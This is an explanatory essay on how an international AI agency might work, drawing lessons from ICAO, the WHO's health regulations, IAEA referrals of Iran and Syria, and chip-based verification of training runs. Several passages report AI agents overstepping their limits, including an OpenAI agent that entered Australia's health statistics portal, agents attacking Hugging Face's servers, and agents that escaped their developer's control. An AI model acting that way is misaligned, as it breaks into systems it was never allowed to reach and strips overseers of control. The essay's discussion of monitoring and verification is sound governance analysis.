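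Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) says nearly all countries adopt ICAO's standards because they must report where their own rules differ, which lets other governments see who has departed from the standards. But other countries can also punish a government that falls short. In 2021, American regulators found that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet ICAO standards and stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States until 2023.

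Governments could similarly restrict sales of AI models from countries that had opted out of an agency's rules. At the Barbados summit in November 2026, Emmanuel Macron argued that agreeing to the principles of the Paris text should be a condition for market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

Aviation also has a shared procedure for investigating accidents. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built and operated the aircraft can send representatives. The investigators try to prevent another crash rather than assign blame. Under such a rule for AI, Australia would have led an inquiry into the OpenAI agent that entered its health statistics portal, and American officials could have taken part. Australia instead did its own review, which found that the agent had not accessed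 sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

#### Infectious disease

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a similar power over a few subjects, including measures to stop diseases from spreading between countries. Its assembly of member states can adopt regulations that bind every member except those that reject them or enter reservations by a deadline. The assembly adopted the current International Health Regulations in 2005, and they took effect in 2007.

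The WHO's members agreed on amendments in June 2024 and had until 19 July 2025 to reject them. The United States rejected them the day before the deadline, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for the states that had not objected. In January 2026 the United States left the WHO.

Under the regulations, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of finding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Officials ask four questions: is the health impact serious, is the event unusual or unexpected, could it spread to other countries, and could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO. The WHO can also ask a government to confirm reports from other sources.

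An AI agency could use a similar test to decide which incidents governments must report. The agency might ask whether the harm was serious, whether the system did something its developer had not expected, whether the system could reach other countries, and whether other governments were likely to block it. Under such a test, the American government would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. The attack did limited damage, but OpenAI had not expected it, and agents that can break into one company's servers can reach servers abroad.

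The WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency after consulting a committee of experts, even if the country with the outbreak disagrees. This is probably the closest existing procedure to the one Norway and Finland want for AI. The declaration lets him issue non-binding recommendations. When he declared an emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, the WHO advised against travel restrictions, but many governments imposed them anyway.

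#### Would opting out ruin an AI rule?

An opt-out procedure would suit the technical side of AI safety. An agency could replace a test as soon as developers learned to pass it without making their models safer. Governments with no AI specialists would get a reasonable standard without having to write one, and a state that disagreed would have to object publicly.

The two governments whose participation matters most would find it easiest to opt out. Costa Rica might accept a rule on testing because it has no reason to object, while the United States might reject it on the last day, as it did with the health amendments. The treaty could let states opt out of particular tests but not of basic duties, such as warning a country when an escaped agent reaches it. The Chicago Convention offers a precedent, since it does not let states depart from ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas. But these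 duties would bind the United States only if it joined the treaty.

### Reporting a breach to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute sets out how the agency reports a state. Inspectors who find that a government has broken its obligations tell the director general, who passes their report to the agency's board. The board has 35 member states, none with a veto. If it agrees, it calls on the government to correct the breach and reports the breach to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

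#### Iran

In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed that the government was building secret nuclear sites. Inspectors then found that Iran had hidden nuclear work from the IAEA for 18 years. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, and the IAEA's board held off reporting Iran to the Council while the talks continued.

The talks broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium. The following month, the board voted 22 to 1, with Russia and China among the 12 abstentions, to find that Iran had broken its obligations, but it gave Iran more time. After Iran broke the seals on its enrichment equipment in January 2006, the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report it to the Council, and this time Russia and China voted in favour.

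The Council began with a presidential statement in March. In July it adopted resolution 1696, which made the suspension of enrichment compulsory, and in December it unanimously imposed sanctions in resolution 1737. The first sanctions came more than four years after the first public evidence. Even so, the board's votes gave Russia and China time to move from abstaining to supporting action, and the inspectors' reports gave all the members the same evidence to discuss.

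#### Syria

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert in September 2007. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria insisted that the building had been an ordinary military site and refused further visits.

In May 2011, the agency concluded that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Council. Russia and China voted against, arguing that a building that no longer existed did not threaten international peace. The Council discussed the report in private that July and took no action.

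The agency followed the same procedure as with Iran, and it arguably had a clearer violation to report. But the Council has no duty to act on a referral, and in 2011 two of its permanent members saw no need for it to act.

#### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no agency that could refer breaches to the Security Council. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose companies' secrets and doubted that they would catch violators. Instead, a few officials in Geneva help members carry out the convention.

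Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention lets a government that suspects another of a breach complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. No government used this article until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Both denied it. Russia proposed that the Council set up a commission of its fifteen members to investigate.

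On 2 November, only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and all ten elected members abstained. Several members said that Russia had not produced credible evidence. A standing inspectorate could have visited the laboratories and published its findings, which might have settled the matter for governments that trusted neither side.

#### What a referral would add for AI

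Any UN member can already bring a dangerous situation to the Council, so an agency would mainly add evidence from people who work for neither the accuser nor the accused. It could also reduce the pressure on small countries. Barbados might hesitate to accuse the United States of letting a developer's AI agents escape, but it could more easily support a report from the agency's inspectors.

An agency can refer a case to the Council only if somebody has broken an obligation. The IAEA could report Iran because Iran had agreed in a treaty to declare its nuclear material. If an AI agency had existed in July 2026, it could have described how OpenAI lost control of its agents, but it could not have named an AI safety treaty that the United States had violated. Governments would first have to create such an obligation through a treaty or a Council decision.

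Even then, the result would depend on which government had broken the rule. If inspectors found that a country with no strong allies was secretly renting out chips to train a prohibited model, the Council might respond as it did to Iran. The United States or China could veto such a response against itself, but other governments could still use the agency's report to justify closing their markets to the company that trained the model.

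### What could AI inspectors see?

Sam Altman and others have suggested the IAEA as a model for AI, according to Lawfare, which warns that the agency has limitations as well as strengths. Much of its success depends on the fact that nobody can make a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, both of which inspectors can weigh. Each site declares how much it has, and the inspectors take samples, seal containers and watch them with cameras. The agency assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for one bomb, so it looks for losses of that size.

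CNAS's *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024) presents control of these materials as a template for AI. The equivalent would be the specialised chips that developers use for training. An inspector who knew how many chips a company had and how long they had run could estimate the largest model it could have trained.

For example, a leading chip of the 2023 generation can do about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, though it might achieve only 40 per cent of that in training. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would do 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations a second. In about 29 days it would do 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. A company with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. The larger cluster would use about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes, so its owner could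 hardly hide it from satellites or the power company.

| | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, sales records and serial numbers | Smuggled chips and older stocks |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use and the buildings themselves | Many small sites, or military sites that a government keeps closed |
| Training runs | How many chips ran, and for how long | Whether the chips were training a model or serving customers |
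| Test results | Whether repeating a test gives the same result | Tests that the company kept to itself |
| Published models | Everything in the published files | What people do with their copies |

Monitoring equipment could help distinguish training from ordinary use. Tracking the finished model would be much harder. Inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium because some is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few portable drives.

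#### The argument against the nuclear comparison

Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, objects that nuclear energy involves well-defined techniques and specific materials, whereas AI is a vague term for something with an enormous range of uses. Atomic bombs are also expensive and difficult to hide, and he does not expect AI weapons to be either. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that people can easily download, copy and modify many advanced models, and that it is uncertain whether AI gives unskilled people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction.

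These are good arguments against inspecting AI in general, but they are weaker against inspecting the few sites where companies train frontier models. Those sites are expensive and need unusual equipment. An agency could concentrate on them and leave the AI in hospitals, schools and phones to national regulators.

Open-weight models are harder to fit into this system. Nobody can recall published weights, so any check meant to stop a dangerous model has to take place before publication. Removing the safeguards later takes far fewer chips than training the model did, so few that the arithmetic above is useless. But any government can download an open model and test the developer's claims about it without the developer's permission.

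#### Keeping secrets

Inspectors might see training methods worth billions of dollars, or learn how a model could help someone attack a power grid. An army may also use the data centre they are inspecting. The United States would be reluctant to let a Chinese inspector near OpenAI's computers, and China would feel the same about an American at DeepSeek.

Chemical companies have similar worries, yet OPCW inspectors regularly visit their plants. Managers can cover sensitive equipment if they show in another way that they are following the rules. The inspectors have access because governments agreed by treaty to allow inspections and then passed laws that bind the companies.

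The OPCW published a report on AI and chemical weapons in March 2026, but it cannot make an AI company in San Francisco hand over its model evaluations, according to Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes but AI companies are not answering*. An AI agency would need its own treaty to get the right to demand them.

#### Inspecting the permanent members

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA's compulsory inspections apply only to states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The treaty lets the Security Council's permanent members keep their weapons, and they open only selected civilian sites to inspectors, and do so voluntarily. Two of those members, the United States and China, are the countries that most need inspecting for AI, so an agency that copied this arrangement would exempt the main developers from compulsory inspections.

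A better precedent for those two countries would be the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear arsenals. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how the treaties used on-site inspections, satellites, data exchanges and a joint commission that decided by consensus. The inspections depended on both governments wanting them, and Russia stopped allowing them in 2023. The last treaty expired in February 2026.

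### How ready is the technology?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, without revealing the developer's secrets. It describes six largely independent approaches. One would use security features inside the chips, and two would use separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. States could combine these approaches, so that if a company tampered with a monitoring device, its engineers might still report the breach.

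The researchers think these approaches could eventually let states verify compliance with confidence. But they think much more development is needed, because engineers have not yet built many of the technologies or tested whether a determined government could defeat them. They also warn that the equipment would need safeguards against abuse, since a device that can monitor every large AI system could give whoever controls it a dangerous amount of power.

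In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* concludes, more pessimistically, that some of the problems of verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution.

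These assessments are easier to reconcile if each rule is considered separately. Governments could use existing methods to begin counting chips in declared data centres and interviewing staff, but they could not yet prove that a rival had no secret training run at a military site. A duty to test models before release is therefore much closer to being verifiable than a worldwide ban on training them.

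*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* also finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute. The ban on blinding lasers fits this pattern, because armies had substitutes. If the pattern holds for AI, better inspection equipment would not be enough to persuade the United States and China to accept limits.

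An agency could at least keep technical details from delaying the treaty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, says that many of its numerical limits are guesses that need further study, and suggests that such details might not belong in the treaty itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA.

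### A new agency or a network of national institutes?

The United States prefers cooperation between governments that have their own expertise. Its testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the international network founded in 2024. Members of the network have run joint exercises, testing the same AI systems and comparing their methods.

Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, also favours a network. He argues that only distributed cooperation can respond to the rapid pace of AI, and he would rather expand existing institutions than consolidate them. National institutes have other advantages. Developers may trust their own government with secrets they would not show an international team, and an institute can begin work on a new danger without first getting approval from many governments.

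A network is less useful when governments do not trust each other. If China reported that a Chinese model had passed the common test, American officials would still have to trust the result without checking it. A network also cannot refer a breach to the Council, and its members may have no right to examine a model, as Britain found when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. Most countries have no institute and would depend on the goodwill of those that do.

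Supporters of an agency can point to growing interest in AI. Leaders mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's 2026 debate, compared with five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Chesterman argued for an international AI agency in 2021, but by May 2025 he saw no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. The appeal by Norway and Finland shows that some appetite now exists, mostly among countries where an agency would have little to inspect.

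Russian interest also seems limited. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

#### Designs for an agency

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A Völkerrechtsblog post describes it as the first formal proposal of this kind from a major power, and argues that a treaty should give the organisation authority over safety standards for civilian AI and the means to monitor compliance. The organisation would also have a shared facility for evaluating frontier models, a pool of computing power and a fund for poorer members. The IAEA similarly offers help with nuclear energy along with inspections, and this kind of help would make an AI agency much more attractive to developing countries. But the United States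 would probably be suspicious of an agency that began as a Chinese initiative.

A more radical design would put the most dangerous work under international control. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* proposes that governments reconsider an international monopoly, which many scholars and officials favoured for nuclear technology in the 1940s. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a system of limits, though it might reduce national sovereignty. The United States proposed one for nuclear energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan, which would have allowed no veto over the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Neither the United States nor China has shown any sign of wanting to hand over its leading AI companies, which are far more valuable than the nuclear industry was then.

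A more modest agency could leave model testing to national institutes and send teams to check that each institute had enough specialists, legal access to developers and the independence to publish a bad result. ICAO works in much the same way, auditing national aviation authorities rather than examining every aircraft itself. Such an agency could be small and would expose fewer secrets. Its audits would also give governments a better reason to trust each other's test results than a promise to share methods would.

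This seems the most practical of the designs, though the current American administration would probably still object. The agency could start with the countries that signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, and its audits could help them decide which foreign models to allow on their markets. But until the United States and China joined, its inspectors would know little about the training runs most likely to produce a system nobody could control.
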